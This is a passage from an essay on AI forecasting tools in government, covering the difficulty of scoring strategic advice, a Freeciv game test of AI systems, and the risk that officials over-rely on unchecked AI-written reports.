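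Such advice is hard to score because the government makes only one choice. If it sends peacekeepers, nobody can see what would have happened without them. Bail courts have the same problem, but they hear thousands of similar cases that researchers can compare, while few strategic decisions have close equivalents. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on. This can show whether a system understands cause and effect within the game's rules, but the results may not carry over to foreign governments, which don't follow such rules.

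Officials could still learn something from a system's short-term record. A system that is badly wrong about next month's negotiations probably doesn't deserve much trust about the next decade. Success is less informative, because a system can do well on short-term questions by finding recent news and noticing that most things stay the same for a few months, skills that don't help much with a question about 2040.

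### The danger of relying too much

Agencies may rely heavily on an unproven tool if it saves labour, as they did with Robodebt and MiDAS, and AI that drafts reports does save labour. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, has said it must be aggressive rather than wait for a "risk-free approach". James Ancell, head of foresight at a British Cabinet Office data centre, warns in *How AI will reshape government analysis* that decision-makers may not always receive data through analysts. In weather forecasting, the people in that role are the ones who know when to ignore a model.

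If people accept a precise probability from a machine as readily as Alexander expects, they may accept a bad estimate as easily as a good one. A strong record on short-term questions could make this worse if officials assume that the machine's strategic advice is reliable too.

The same agency could neglect AI advice that is accurate and rely too much on AI advice that nobody has checked. Officials who mainly want to avoid blame would have reason to ignore a scored forecast that a favoured policy will fail, because it is awkward for everyone involved. They would also have reason to circulate a fluent AI-written memo supporting the policy, because it is useful and hard to prove wrong.

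An agency could find out whether this is happening by having analysts, for a random sample of reports, write down their own judgment and a probability before they see the AI's draft. The agency would then know how often the draft changed their minds and, once the outcomes were known, whether the changes were improvements. This would add a few minutes to each report in the sample. Many analysts have had good reason to avoid a record of their own accuracy, and this process would create one.
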